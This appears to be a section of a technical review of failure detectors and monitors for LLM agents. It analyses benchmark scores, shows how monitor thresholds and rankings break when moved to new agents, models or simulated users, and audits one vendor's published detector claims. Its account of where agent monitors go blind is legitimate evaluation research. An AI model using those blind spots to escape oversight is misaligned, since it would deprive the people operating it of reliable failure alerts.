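The best published scores on these benchmarks range from about 25% to nearly 60%, but the tasks differ. The table gives the highest step accuracies for methods not trained on the benchmark's own labels, though published systems for Who&When may have used related training data.

| Benchmark | Runs tested | Best step accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
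| Who&When, generated systems | 126 | 51.6% | RAFFLES |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 58 | 29.3% | CHIEF |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 33.3% | Agent that can rerun the system and knows the correct answer |
| Who&When Pro, ALFAgent only | 311 | 58.8% | GPT-4.1 |
| Traverse, software engineering | Part of 1,423 | 26.8% | Best of six frontier models |
| Traverse, computer use | Part of 1,423 | 32.3% | Best of six frontier models |

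Traverse is the hardest of these for current models, probably because its runs are long and its failures occurred naturally. In the larger collection it draws on, software engineering runs average 28 steps and computer-use runs average 33, with some reaching 200. Rahman and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that accuracy fell further as runs got longer. Unlike Who&When, Traverse also includes successful runs, so it can test both detection and attribution on one set of traces.

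Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Scout, on their annotations, and it found the first mistake more often than any of the six larger models. Part of that lead may come from learning Traverse's labelling rule, which the other models were given only in a prompt. Scout also did well on scientific tasks it had not seen, although the annotators applied the same rule there. In a test that did not use the labels, they had Scout choose the best of an agent's several attempts at the same task. This raised success on Terminal-Bench by 8.4 percentage points, to 90.2%, with smaller gains of 2.4 points on SWE-bench and 3.1 on the scientific tasks. The result is good evidence that Scout recognises better runs, but weaker evidence about attribution, because choosing between runs does not require finding the exact step where one went wrong.

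A developer whose detector was built on other labels should adapt it to the benchmark's definition before testing it. A detector trained to find every error, as in TRAIL, needs a fixed rule for picking one step, such as the earliest finding that later steps depend on. For a prompted judge, the developer should state the benchmark's definition in the prompt, as Naagarajan and Streif did with the give-up rule. The developer can then publish scores with and without the change. If accuracy rises sharply, the detector was finding plausible steps under a different definition. If accuracy stays near the positional baseline, it is more likely that the detector cannot find the step.

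A newly labeled benchmark may not contain new traces. TraceElephant and MP-Bench both ran CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on GAIA and AssistantBench, the same systems and task sources as Who&When. Only TraceElephant's 44 failed SWE-Agent runs, on SWE-bench tasks, differ from Who&When in both agent and task. *ReCast* (2026) tests its method on 175 of the other TraceElephant runs and reports that none exactly matches a failed run in its training data. This check rules out copied traces, but it would miss a second run on the same GAIA question. Traverse took its software engineering and computer-use runs from existing collections, including TRAIL, so a detector built on TRAIL may be tested on some of its own training traces with new labels.

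## Testing on other agents, models and environments

A detector can get worse in two ways when it moves to a new agent, language model or environment. It may rank runs less well, so that failures no longer score above successes. Or it may rank them as well as before while all the scores rise or fall, so that the old threshold no longer fits. Choosing a new threshold fixes only the second problem, so a test on new traces should measure the two separately.

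### How far a threshold can drift

Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of them. If every score is 0.5 higher on a new agent, the threshold is 1.145 standard deviations above the new average, and 13% of successful runs exceed it. If every score is 1.0 higher, 26% do. AUROC stays the same, because adding a constant to every score does not change which of two runs scores higher.

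The table below shows this for a detector with an AUROC of 0.85, assuming that 50 of 1,000 runs fail and that the scores of failed and successful runs have the same spread.

| Change in every score | False-positive rate | Failures caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.4% | 6 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 12 | 15 |
| None | 5% | 21 | 48 |
| +0.5 | 13% | 31 | 120 |
| +1.0 | 26% | 40 | 247 |

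Reviewers will notice an upward drift because their workload grows, but a downward drift is easier to miss. At a drift of −1.0, the detector raises only ten alerts, six of which are real failures. Its precision rises from 0.31 to about 0.61, but it misses 44 of the 50 failures.

Naagarajan and Streif's results contain an example of each kind of loss. Their text-embedding score has an AUROC of 0.694 on airline tasks and 0.612 on retail tasks, but only 0.551 on the two combined. This is probably because scores are higher overall in one domain, so comparisons between a failure in one domain and a success in the other are often wrong. A single threshold for both domains would have the same problem. With transcript length, the ranking itself fails to transfer. Failed airline runs tend to be longer than successful ones (AUROC 0.740), while failed retail runs tend to be slightly shorter (0.456),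 and changing the threshold cannot correct that reversal.

### Monitors fitted on Qwen and run on Llama

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tests a monitor that takes about 200 microseconds per step and learns only from successful runs. A small model predicts the next step's text features, token uncertainty and action details, and the prediction error, on a standardised scale, gives the surprise $z_t$. The monitor adds up the surprise separately for each of these three channels:

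$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

The allowance $\kappa$ keeps ordinary variation from building up. The run's score is the largest of the three totals, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set on successful runs.

The monitor was fitted on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and then scored runs by Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks, with matched tools and injected failures. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it flagged 75% of the successful runs. Its AUROC rose to 0.885 when it was recalibrated on Llama's runs, so the failures were detectable.

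Both the monitor's ranking and its threshold had failed. In the normal model above, shifting all scores equally by 2.3 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 75% but leave AUROC unchanged. A new threshold doesn't change AUROC either, so for AUROC to recover to 0.885, recalibration must have included refitting what the monitor treats as normal behaviour.

Under this formula, both losses could have the same cause. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 and ordinary steps by Llama have an average surprise of 1.0 instead of 0 because Llama writes differently from Qwen. The total then grows by about 0.5 per step in every run. After 20 steps it is around 10 whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the score mostly measures the length of the run.

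The monitor also performed at chance when moved from Qwen 7B to Qwen 3B. That result is harder to interpret because recalibrating on the 3B runs raised AUROC only to 0.556, so failures in those runs may be hard to detect with any calibration.

Recall can also fall on a new agent because its runs end sooner after trouble starts, even if the monitor itself works as well as before. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, after recalibration, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.794 but caught only 38% of failures, compared with 57% for Qwen at the same false-alarm budget. The median Gemini failure left four steps between the start of the trouble and the end of the run, compared with eight for Qwen. Among failures with a similar number of steps left, the monitor caught 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

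Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also affect how well monitors work. In 30 runs at a temperature of 0.9, with no injected failures, 11 runs failed. Monitors with their original calibration ranked these failures at or below chance, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. When successful runs at 0.9 were used as the reference instead, the false-positive rate was still 36%. Temperature was not the only change, because seven of the 11 failures differed in kind from the injected failures in the other tests. In those seven, the agent silently stopped, which the monitor cannot detect.

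The same paper applies its monitors to two benchmarks from other groups. AUROC was similar on both, but the share of failures caught differed.

| Benchmark | Failure label | AUROC | Failures caught | Expected from the normal model at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj-2K | Task failed | 0.745 | 4.8% | 24% |
| ATBench | Run was unsafe | 0.779 | 31.1% | 29% |

The paper concludes that on AFTraj-2K the ranking transferred and the threshold did not. If threshold shift were the whole explanation, the actual false-positive rate under the normal model would have been about 0.5% instead of 5%. Another possible explanation is that most failures end within three steps of the first mistake, which may be enough to raise their scores above a typical success but not above the most unusual 5% of successes. In that case, a new threshold could help only by causing many more false alarms. Measuring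 the false-positive rate on the 1,111 successful AFTraj-2K runs would distinguish the two explanations.

### Deterministic checks that transferred unchanged

The paper also tests three fixed checks with no learned parameters or thresholds. The first recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. The second confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. The third compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return.

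The author wrote the checks after reading failures in one set of 120 Qwen runs, then froze them and collected 120 more runs from new task seeds. On the second set, recomputing totals caught 54% of the failures, and adding the required-call check raised that to 93%. Neither raised an alarm on the 64 successful runs. The unchanged checks then caught all 110 failures in 120 Llama 3.1 8B runs and raised no alarm on the ten successes.

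The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that flagged every run would also catch 110 out of 110. The evidence against false alarms comes from only ten healthy runs. The detector flagged none of them, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The evidence is much stronger for the format check, which flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs across the paper's labelled collections. That puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at about 0.2%. The format check flagged 46% of the runs with corrupted context and 44% of those with loops, but none of the other injected failures.

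These checks transfer between agents because they compare a run with its own tool results instead of with another agent's habits. But they depend on the tools and tasks. A list of required calls for one task is no use for another, and a developer who moves to a new environment has to write and test new checks.

### Changing the simulated customer

An environment can change while the agent, tasks and tools stay the same. When GPT-4o simulated the τ-bench customer for a Llama 3.1 8B agent, Naagarajan and Streif's text embedding had an AUROC of 0.805 and their activation signal 0.781. They then replaced GPT-4o with a local open-weight model, keeping the agent's decoding deterministic in both setups. The text embedding's AUROC fell to 0.547, while the activation signal's was 0.810.

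The original set has only 21 successful runs, so its AUROCs have intervals about 0.2 wide. The activation signal's small rise could easily be chance, but the text signal's fall is too large to dismiss as chance. In a larger set of 660 runs, the text signal was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.551, and the activation signal reached 0.787.

The text signal encodes only what the agent writes, so the customer model must affect it indirectly, through the agent's replies or through which runs succeed. Recalibration seems unlikely to help, since Naagarajan and Streif normally score each set against its own successful runs. A developer who validates a text-based detector with one simulated customer should therefore repeat the test with another before claiming the detector works on the benchmark, let alone with real customers.

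Activation signals have a different weakness, which is that a reference built on one model may not work on another. Llama 8B produces 4,096 activation values at the layer the detector reads, Qwen 7B produces 3,584 and Llama 70B produces 8,192, so a reference built on one of them cannot be used to score the others. Mistral 24B and Qwen 32B both produce 5,120, but there is no reason to expect the same position to hold the same information in two separately trained models. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that their reference does not carry over to a different agent.

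Updating a model is a smaller change than switching to a different one, but it can also make an activation monitor out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies this problem in two open-weight models, including compressed versions, though several of those were available only for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper states that it has not established how far its findings apply to other models.

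### One-class attribution on an unfamiliar benchmark

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, which learns from successful runs to find faulty steps in failed ones. OAT runs each step through Qwen3.5-27B and compresses the resulting activations to 64 numbers. A small neural network learns how these numbers change over a successful run. In a failed run, a step's score is the squared distance between its actual numbers and those the network reconstructs.

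Yeh and colleagues trained on 80% of 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a tool-calling benchmark, with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. They labelled 88 failed runs for the in-domain test. For the out-of-distribution test, they used Who&When's 184 failed runs, which GPT-4o agents produced.

| | MCP-Atlas | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for ranking steps within a failed run | 0.629 | 0.758 |
| F1, OAT's three highest-scoring steps | 0.420 | 0.225 |
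| F1, OAT's steps above a threshold | 0.435 | 0.211 |
| F1, GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Precision, OAT's three highest-scoring steps | 0.321 | 0.150 |
| Precision, one random step | 0.284 | 0.137 |

The higher AUROC on Who&When does not mean that OAT works better on unfamiliar agents. MCP-Atlas labels mark every step that contributed to the failure, whereas Who&When labels mark only one decisive step. The systems, tasks and run lengths also differ.

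Most of OAT's seven-point lead in F1 over GPT-5 on Who&When comes from naming three steps per run. Three random steps would include the labelled one in about 42% of these runs, for an F1 of about 0.21, and OAT's three steps include it in 45%. OAT's AUROC of 0.758 is better evidence that it can locate the labelled step. Based on the label positions that Naagarajan and Streif report, a rule that scores earlier steps higher would have an AUROC of about 0.60.

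Before running OAT on Who&When, Yeh and colleagues used a method called CORAL to adjust the Who&When activations so that their variances and correlations matched those from MCP-Atlas. OAT was therefore not entirely frozen for this test. CORAL used no labels, but it used the test traces, so a user would need a batch of traces from the new agent before scoring any. Yeh and colleagues also added a gate that dampens unfamiliar signals, which raised AUROC by 0.172 on Who&When and lowered it by 0.028 on MCP-Atlas. If that comparison influenced their decision to include the gate, the 0.758 is partly a development score.

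The threshold in the third row allows OAT to flag 20% of the steps in successful MCP-Atlas runs. That rate may be tolerable when a developer already knows a run failed and wants a shortlist of steps. The threshold would not work as an alarm for whole runs, because a successful ten-step run would have an 89% chance of at least one flag if the steps were independent.

### Four benchmarks without a transfer test

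*PrefixGuard* reports results on WebArena, τ²-bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench, with traces from 39 language models in 17 agent implementations. The researchers trained a separate monitor for each benchmark and each warning horizon (how many steps ahead the monitor tries to predict), so the results do not show whether a monitor trained on one benchmark works on another. Every task in a test set also occurs in the training set, and the paper notes that it does not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents.

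Within each benchmark, the monitor ranked risky moments better than every baseline at all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Its average AUPRC gain over the best baseline ranged from 12.0 points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena. Recall, averaged over horizons, was between 56% and 93%. These results are good evidence that the training method works on several kinds of task when developers have thousands of labelled runs from each.

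For failures within three steps on TerminalBench, *PrefixGuard* had an AUPRC of 0.556 and a prompted judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 0.107, on a smaller sample. This comparison is less even because the judge had no training on these tasks, whereas *PrefixGuard* had on average about 270 training runs of each one. Holding out whole tasks from training would show how much of the gap remains on new tasks.

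The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target when little changed. With a target of 10%, it averaged between 7.2% and 9.1% on WebArena test runs and between 10.8% and 13.1% on τ²-bench. The τ²-bench rate exceeded the target at all six horizons, but these results are not independent, because they use the same calibration and test runs. With 718 successful runs in each set, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so even the highest rate is only about two standard deviations above the target. The Qwen monitor's 75% rate on Llama is far too high to be explained by chance.

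A pooled rate can also hide differences between agents. If four agents contribute equally and their false-positive rates are 3%, 5%, 7% and 25%, the average is 10%, but the threshold is wrong for the last agent. Reporting the rate for each agent would reveal this.

The existing data are enough to test whether the monitors transfer to new models. TerminalBench contributes 34,397 runs by 31 models, so the researchers could train on 30 models and test on the one left out, repeating this for each model. Testing across benchmarks would take more work because each monitor has its own step parser and vocabulary.

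### Prevalence and precision

Precision depends on prevalence, and a new agent usually fails more or less often than the old one. The odds that an alert is a real failure are

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector has a recall of about 63% at a false-positive rate of 10%, so an alert multiplies the odds of failure by about 6.3. The first row below uses the prevalence of failure in their set, where 144 of 165 runs failed.

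| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 550 | 13 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 315 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 32 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 0.06 |

When an agent improves and fails less often, the same detector looks worse. If 1% of runs fail, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.64% to keep its recall and have half its alerts be real. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 470 successful runs with no false alarms.

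A weaker agent can make a detector look more precise because more of the agent's runs fail. In the tests of deterministic checks, 47% of the second set of Qwen runs failed, compared with 92% of the Llama runs. A detector that flagged runs at random would have a precision of 0.47 on those Qwen runs and 0.92 on the Llama runs. Comparing precision between agents is fair only after recalculating it at the same failure rate, using the detector's measured recall and false-positive rate on each agent.

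### Why failed runs alone cannot show transfer

Who&When has no successful runs, so it cannot be used to measure a false-positive rate, and any detector that raises an alert on it has a precision of 1.

Testing a detector only on failed runs can make threshold drift look like an improvement. In the first table of this section, raising every score by 1.0 increases recall from 43% to 79%, but it also increases the false alarm rate from 5% to 26%. A researcher who tested the frozen detector only on the new agent's failures might conclude that it works better on that agent, because measuring false alarms requires successful runs.

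The successful runs should come from the same agent, tools and period as the failures, and preferably from the same tasks. If they come from a different benchmark, the detector could tell the two groups apart by recognising the agent.

### Freezing the threshold or recalibrating it

On a new agent, a developer can test the detector unchanged, change only its threshold, or change the threshold and refit its model of normal behaviour. Each option needs different traces from the new agent and supports a different claim.

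| What changes | Traces needed from the new agent | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Labelled successes and failures for testing | The shipped detector and threshold work on this agent |
| The threshold | The same, plus separate successes for calibration | The scores transfer, and a local threshold makes them usable |
| The reference and the threshold | The same, plus separate successes for refitting | The method works when users have enough local data |

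The AUROC of 0.885 on Llama runs after recalibration is evidence that the method can work on that model. But a customer who installed the version fitted on Qwen would still get alarms on three-quarters of successful Llama runs. Publishing only the recalibrated score would therefore be misleading if the product comes with a fixed reference and threshold, and reasonable if the installation instructions require recalibration and state how many successful runs it takes.

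A developer can get all three results from one collection of traces by running the frozen detector first, then testing the recalibrated versions on runs that were not used for refitting or calibration.

Collecting the successful runs may take the most work. At Llama's success rate of 10 in 120, obtaining 100 successes would take about 1,200 runs. Agents that fail often are the ones that most need monitoring, but they produce few successful runs for calibrating a monitor. Naagarajan and Streif had this problem on τ-bench, where only the Llama 3.1 models succeeded often enough for a reference to be built from their runs. On τ²-bench, the successes were too few and too unrepresentative to give stable results.

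Errors in the success labels also affect the threshold more than the ranking. Naagarajan and Streif found that their activation signal remains useful when about 30% of the calibration runs are unrecognised failures. But those failures tend to have high scores, which raise a quantile threshold. In the normal model, with an AUROC of 0.787 and a 10% false-alarm target, mislabelling 30% of the calibration runs in this way would cut recall from 44% to 25%.

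After deployment, the share of runs that raise an alert gives an early warning of drift without labels. In the first table, it rises from about 7% to 15% when every score rises by 0.5. A higher failure rate can have the same effect, since the unshifted detector would also flag 15% of runs if about 27% of them failed. Reviewing a random sample of the alerts separates the two explanations, because precision would be about 0.2 if the scores had shifted and 0.76 if more runs were failing. The check is worth repeating after a change to the model, prompt, tools, temperature or simulated user.

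### Which agents the evidence covers

| Study | Agents that produced the traces | What changed in the main transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* | Qwen 2.5 7B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent model |
| Yeh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B for training, GPT-4o for the unfamiliar test | Model, agent system, tasks and labelling rule |
| *PrefixGuard* | 39 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | None |
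| Naagarajan and Streif | Llama 3.1 8B for the user swap; other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models elsewhere | Simulated customer |

None of these studies reports a transfer result for a 2026 frontier agent. The newest agent model they name in a transfer test is Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. It produced OAT's training runs, not the unfamiliar runs. Some of *PrefixGuard*'s 39 models may be newer, but its monitors were trained on runs from the same pool of agents.

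Developers also generally cannot use detectors that need the agent's activations on closed frontier models, because providers do not expose them. OAT avoids this by having an open model read the transcript, as it did for GPT-4o. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* needs structured tool results but does not require token probabilities. Removing those probabilities left its AUROC unchanged on four sets of traces.

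With stronger agents, failures rather than successes become hard to collect. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs, a developer needs only about 105 runs to collect 100 successes for setting a local threshold, but about 1,200 runs to collect 60 failures for measuring recall. A developer who injects failures to save time would have to show that the detector also catches natural ones.

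## A worked audit of one detector's published scores

Pisama sells failure detectors for AI agents, most of them hand-written rules. The rules count repeated tool calls, compare an agent's state before and after a step, or check whether an answer uses the facts in its input. The company published scores on TRAIL, Who&When and its own labelled data in posts by Tuomo Nikulainen, with enough detail to check some of the arithmetic. The posts record Pisama's own claims and are not independent evidence of how well the detectors work.

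*Heuristic Detectors vs LLM Judges* (Nikulainen, April 2026) reports a joint accuracy of 60.1% on TRAIL with 100% precision, at no model cost. In cross-validation, 18 detectors had a mean F1 of 0.701 on Pisama's own data, which consist of 7,212 labelled entries from 13 outside sources. On Who&When, the rules alone named the right agent in 31.0% of cases and the right step in 16.8%. Adding one call to Claude Sonnet 4 raised these figures to 60.3% and 24.1%.

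In May, Nikulainen added in *Why Heuristic Detectors Beat LLMs at Finding Agent Failures* that the 100% precision covers 481 detections, that the rules miss roughly 40% of failures, and that precision is lower outside TRAIL. Precision there averages 0.81 across 57 detectors on 8,051 entries. It would be lower still on an agent that rarely fails. If half of those entries were failures, a detector with 0.81 precision on them would have 0.18 precision on an agent that fails in 5% of runs.

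### Whether Pisama set anything on TRAIL

Nikulainen describes the calibration data as separate from the two benchmarks, which is some evidence that it excludes TRAIL's traces. But the data's sources include GAIA and SWE-bench traces, so Pisama may have calibrated its detectors on other runs of TRAIL's tasks. Such overlap probably matters less for a rule that counts repeated calls than for a trained model, because the rule cannot memorise an answer.

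Version 1.5.0 of Pisama's core package adjusts thresholds to the platform that runs the agent. Its list of platforms includes LangGraph, AutoGen and several others, but neither of the agents that produced TRAIL's traces, so someone had to pick a setting for TRAIL or accept a default.

The scores also depend on how Pisama's detectors were matched to TRAIL's error categories. Pisama reports an F1 of 1.000 for "specification", which is not a category in TRAIL's taxonomy (Deshpande et al.). Suppose 20 of the 481 alerts were specification alerts on errors that TRAIL labels as formatting errors. Precision for the same detector would be 100% if the mapping counted that pairing as a match and 95.8% if it didn't. A mapping is legitimate if it was written before the first test and not adjusted after reading the mismatches, which would be tuning on the test set.

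The posts and package pages do not state that Pisama set a threshold or mapping on TRAIL, or give the date when it froze either one. Pisama may therefore have tuned on TRAIL, but this is unproven. The April post refers readers to a repository of benchmark scripts, and a dated history of the mapping and thresholds there would help settle the question.

### What the 60.1% counts

If all 481 detections were correct and they make up 60.1% of the labelled errors, there were 800 errors. With TRAIL's published totals of 841 and 835, the score would be 57.2% or 57.6%. Pisama may have left out about 40 errors in categories that none of its detectors covers, such as rate limiting, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. Including those errors would lower the score by only about three percentage points.

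The rule for matching alerts to labels could matter far more. If Pisama had divided by predicted errors and used the same matching rule for both scores, 100% precision would also mean 100% joint accuracy. The 60.1% joint accuracy therefore looks like recall, and Nikulainen describes the other 40% as misses.

The posts don't specify whether a hit had to match the span as well as the category, as TRAIL's official metric requires. Detectors in Pisama's core package return a yes or no for the whole trace, with a severity and some evidence, although the hosted service also lists affected spans. TRAIL's GAIA traces average eight spans and its SWE-bench traces 33, so finding the span is a large part of the task. Dropping one of the two requirements can triple a score: on the GAIA traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 54.6% for location alone and 18.3% for location and category together.

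The comparison with language models has smaller problems. The 11.0% that Nikulainen gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers both parts of TRAIL, while the 9.2% for o3 and 4.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cover only GAIA, because the SWE-bench traces did not fit in those models' context windows. Nikulainen gives the best language model's F1 as 0.00 on both context handling and task orchestration, but Deshpande and colleagues report 0.18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on context handling and 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on task orchestration. For tool selection, Nikulainen's posts give about 0.57, which is higher than the paper's 0.53.

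All of these baselines read a whole trace at once. The GPT-5.4 grader described earlier judges one span at a time and scored above 60% on both parts of TRAIL. Its scores are divided by the number of predicted errors, so they are not directly comparable with Pisama's. They still suggest that much of the gap comes from how a detector splits up the trace, and less from an advantage of rules over language models.

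Pisama's scores by category also show roughly where the misses are. With no false positives, recall is F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.978 on context handling means a recall of 96%, and 0.829 on goal deviation means 71%. Recall is above 70% in all six categories that Nikulainen lists but only 60% overall, so the 319 missed errors must be concentrated in the unlisted categories. Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance, which make up 42% of TRAIL's errors, are not listed under those names.

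### How many false positives were possible

A precision of 100% is informative only if the detectors had enough chances to be wrong. The number of chances depends on the unit Pisama scored, which the posts do not specify.

| Unit of scoring | Clean cases in TRAIL | Highest false-positive rate consistent with no false alarms (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | 4 | 53% |
| Spans | 1,412 | 0.2% |
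| Labelled errors only | 0 | Any rate |

The span count comes from Deshpande and colleagues, who found at least one error in 575 of 1,987 spans. The percentages assume that the cases are independent. If Pisama scored spans and had no false alarms on the error-free spans, the result would be very strong.

There is some reason to doubt that it did. Researchers who checked the annotations on 63 TRAIL traces changed the labels on more than 5% of the spans, so even a flawless detector would probably have a few mismatches with the labels over 481 alerts. The detectors might fire only in the clearest cases, or a looser matching rule might have counted near misses as hits.

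Pisama may instead have treated each labelled error as a test case and checked whether the matching detector fired. As on Who&When, precision would then be 100% for any detector, and accuracy would equal recall. The published figures fit this pattern, but they don't prove that Pisama scored TRAIL this way.

### The loop detector's two scores

Pisama's loop detector has an F1 of 1.000 on TRAIL's Resource Abuse category, which covers repeated tool calls, and 0.652 on Pisama's own data. Pisama's *The 17 Ways AI Agents Break in Production* attributes the drop to borderline cases in real traces, such as legitimate retries, deliberate iteration and recaps that resemble loops.

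Easier cases could well explain part of the gap. But TRAIL's traces also come from real agents, and its loop labels were hard to get right. A third of the reviewers' changes on the SWE-bench traces, and about a fifth on GAIA, were in the Resource Abuse category. A detector that matches every label in that category has done surprisingly well, unless the scoring was lenient.

Different scoring could produce both F1 scores without any change in the detector. Suppose it catches every loop in both datasets, but 51.6% of its alerts on Pisama's data are false. Its precision there is 0.484 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.484 × 1 / (0.484 + 1), or 0.652. On a test made up only of labelled loops, the same detector has an F1 of 1.000 because no alert can be false.

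Tuning on TRAIL could also raise the first score. However, changing the number of repeats that triggers an alert gives a perfect score only if some threshold separates every labelled loop from everything else, which is unlikely when reviewers revised so many of the labels. Scoring is therefore the most likely main cause, probably together with easier cases. Measuring precision and recall on each dataset with one frozen version of the detector and one scoring rule would test this.

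### The mean of 0.701

Nikulainen lists F1 scores for 17 of the 18 detectors, which average 0.783. Even if the missing detector scored zero, the mean of all 18 would be 0.739, so the stated mean of 0.701 must come from a different calculation.

The listed scores might come from thresholds chosen on all the data and the mean from held-out folds, in which case threshold bias would explain the difference. Pisama's grading fits this, because three detectors with listed scores between 0.703 and 0.800 are in the "beta" tier, which covers scores of 0.40 to 0.70. However, *The 17 Ways AI Agents Break in Production* describes one listed score, the injection detector's 0.667, as cross-validated.

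The scores also seem to rest on few failures. F1 depends on whole numbers of correct alerts and mistakes (false alarms and misses), so small counts can produce only certain values. The list contains 12 different values below 1.000, and each can come from 17 or fewer correct alerts. The loop detector's 0.652, for example, fits 15 correct alerts and 16 mistakes. Fewer than a third of the three-decimal values in this range can come from such small counts, so all 12 are very unlikely to do so by chance. If the loop detector's counts really are 15 and 16, its F1 has a margin of error of about ±0.16.

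Four detectors score 0.667. A detector that flags every case gets that score when half the cases are failures, but so does one that raises no false alarms and misses half the failures. Pisama says its injection detector has high precision, which fits the second case better. Publishing precision and recall would show which of the four detectors, if any, have no skill.

### Counting the Who&When cases

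Pisama's rows do not all seem to cover the same set of runs, based on converting their percentages back into whole numbers out of all 184 or out of the 58 hand-built ones.

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 31.0% | 16.8% | 57 and 31 of 184 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.7% | 15.5% | 23 and 9 of 58 |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 24.1% | 35 and 14 of 58 |
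| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60.3% | 22.4% | 35 and 13 of 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.0% | 19.0% | 29 and 11 of 58 |

A score of 16.8% can't be a whole number out of 58, because 9 out of 58 is 15.5% and 10 out of 58 is 17.2%. Likewise, the step accuracies of 15.5%, 22.4% and 24.1% can't be whole numbers out of 184. Pisama most likely ran the rules on all of Who&When and the language models only on the hand-built runs. This is an inference, since the posts don't mention such a difference. If it is right, the first row can't be used to measure what adding a language model contributes.

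Nikulainen writes that the combination with Sonnet 4 beats GPT-5.4 Mini on both measures, but the agent scores are tied, and the lead on steps is probably one run, 14 against 13. A result of 14 out of 58 has a 95% interval of about 15% to 37%, so the test is too small to rank the two systems.

The comparison omits Sonnet 4 without the rules. In the AgenTracer paper's tests, that model identified the correct step in 11 of the 58 hand-built runs. The rules may have added about three correct steps, but the prompts differed, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The posts also do not state whether the models were given each task's correct answer.

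The rules' 16.8% looks better than it should next to the 14.2% that the April post credits to o1. Zhang and colleagues obtained the 14.2% with GPT-4o, not o1, and gave the generated and hand-built systems equal weight. The rules' score is 31 out of 184 runs, which gives more weight to the generated systems, where the step is easier to guess. Random guessing scores 11.6% with equal weights and 14.4% over all 184 runs, and that 2.8-point difference is larger than the rules' lead of 2.6 points. A positional baseline that names the second step in generated runs and the last step in hand-built runs would score about 22%. The rules were built for detection, so a weak result here is little evidence of how well they detect failures.

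The April comparison may understate the improvement with Sonnet 4. The best method in the original paper found 8.77% of the steps on the hand-built system, so 24.1% there would be a clear improvement. It would still be slightly below RAFFLES and CHIEF, which got 16 and 17 of the 58 right (27.6% and 29.3%).

### Whether outsiders can check the scores

In April, Nikulainen wrote that all calibration data, benchmark scripts and detector source code were open. According to the page for version 0.7.0 of the Python package, which Pisama released in September, the package's repository does not contain calibration data or the managed detection tiers. Both statements can be true, because Nikulainen named a different repository in April. But anyone who reads the installed package's source will not find the data behind the 0.701 score.

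It is also unclear which software produced the scores. *The 17 Ways AI Agents Break in Production* attributes the 60.1% to 20 core detectors. Version 1.5.0 of Pisama's core package has only five, which cover loops, repetition, cost, hallucination and coordination, so it could not reproduce the scores on context handling or goal deviation. Version 0.7.0 of the main package lists 20, including detectors for both, but its page does not link that version to the TRAIL result. Pisama now warns users that a run may have failed even if the detectors found nothing in its trace, and that reporting which checks ran does not calibrate the detectors' confidence scores.

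| Claim | Evidence | Missing record |
|---|---|---|
| 60.1% joint accuracy on TRAIL | 481 correct alerts fit 800 errors, and the figure looks like recall | Matching rule, excluded errors, dated category mapping, software version |
| 100% precision on TRAIL | No false positives reported in 481 alerts; the number of clean cases scored is unknown | Unit of scoring and all alerts on clean spans |
| Loop F1 of 1.000 on TRAIL | The same detector scores 0.652 on Pisama's own data | Thresholds, and precision and recall on both datasets |
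| Mean F1 of 0.701 in cross-validation | The 17 listed scores average 0.783 and fit small counts | Confusion table for each detector, the 18th score, and how related traces were split |
| Rules beat the best published step accuracy on Who&When | 16.8% fits 31 of 184 runs, where random guessing scores 14.4% | Run identifiers and the answer for each run |
| Rules and Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.4 Mini on Who&When | Agents tied at 35 of 58, steps 14 against 13 (inferred counts) | Sonnet 4 without the rules, and whether the models saw the correct answer |
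| All calibration data are open | The later package repository excludes them | Location and version of the 7,212 entries |

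## Replicating a detector's result and deciding what claim it supports

Checking the arithmetic can show whether a company's published figures are consistent, as it did with Pisama's, but someone else has to run the detector to find out whether it works. That person can repeat the calculation, repeat the study on fresh traces, or test the frozen detector on traces from a new source. People call all three replication, but a detector can pass one and fail another.

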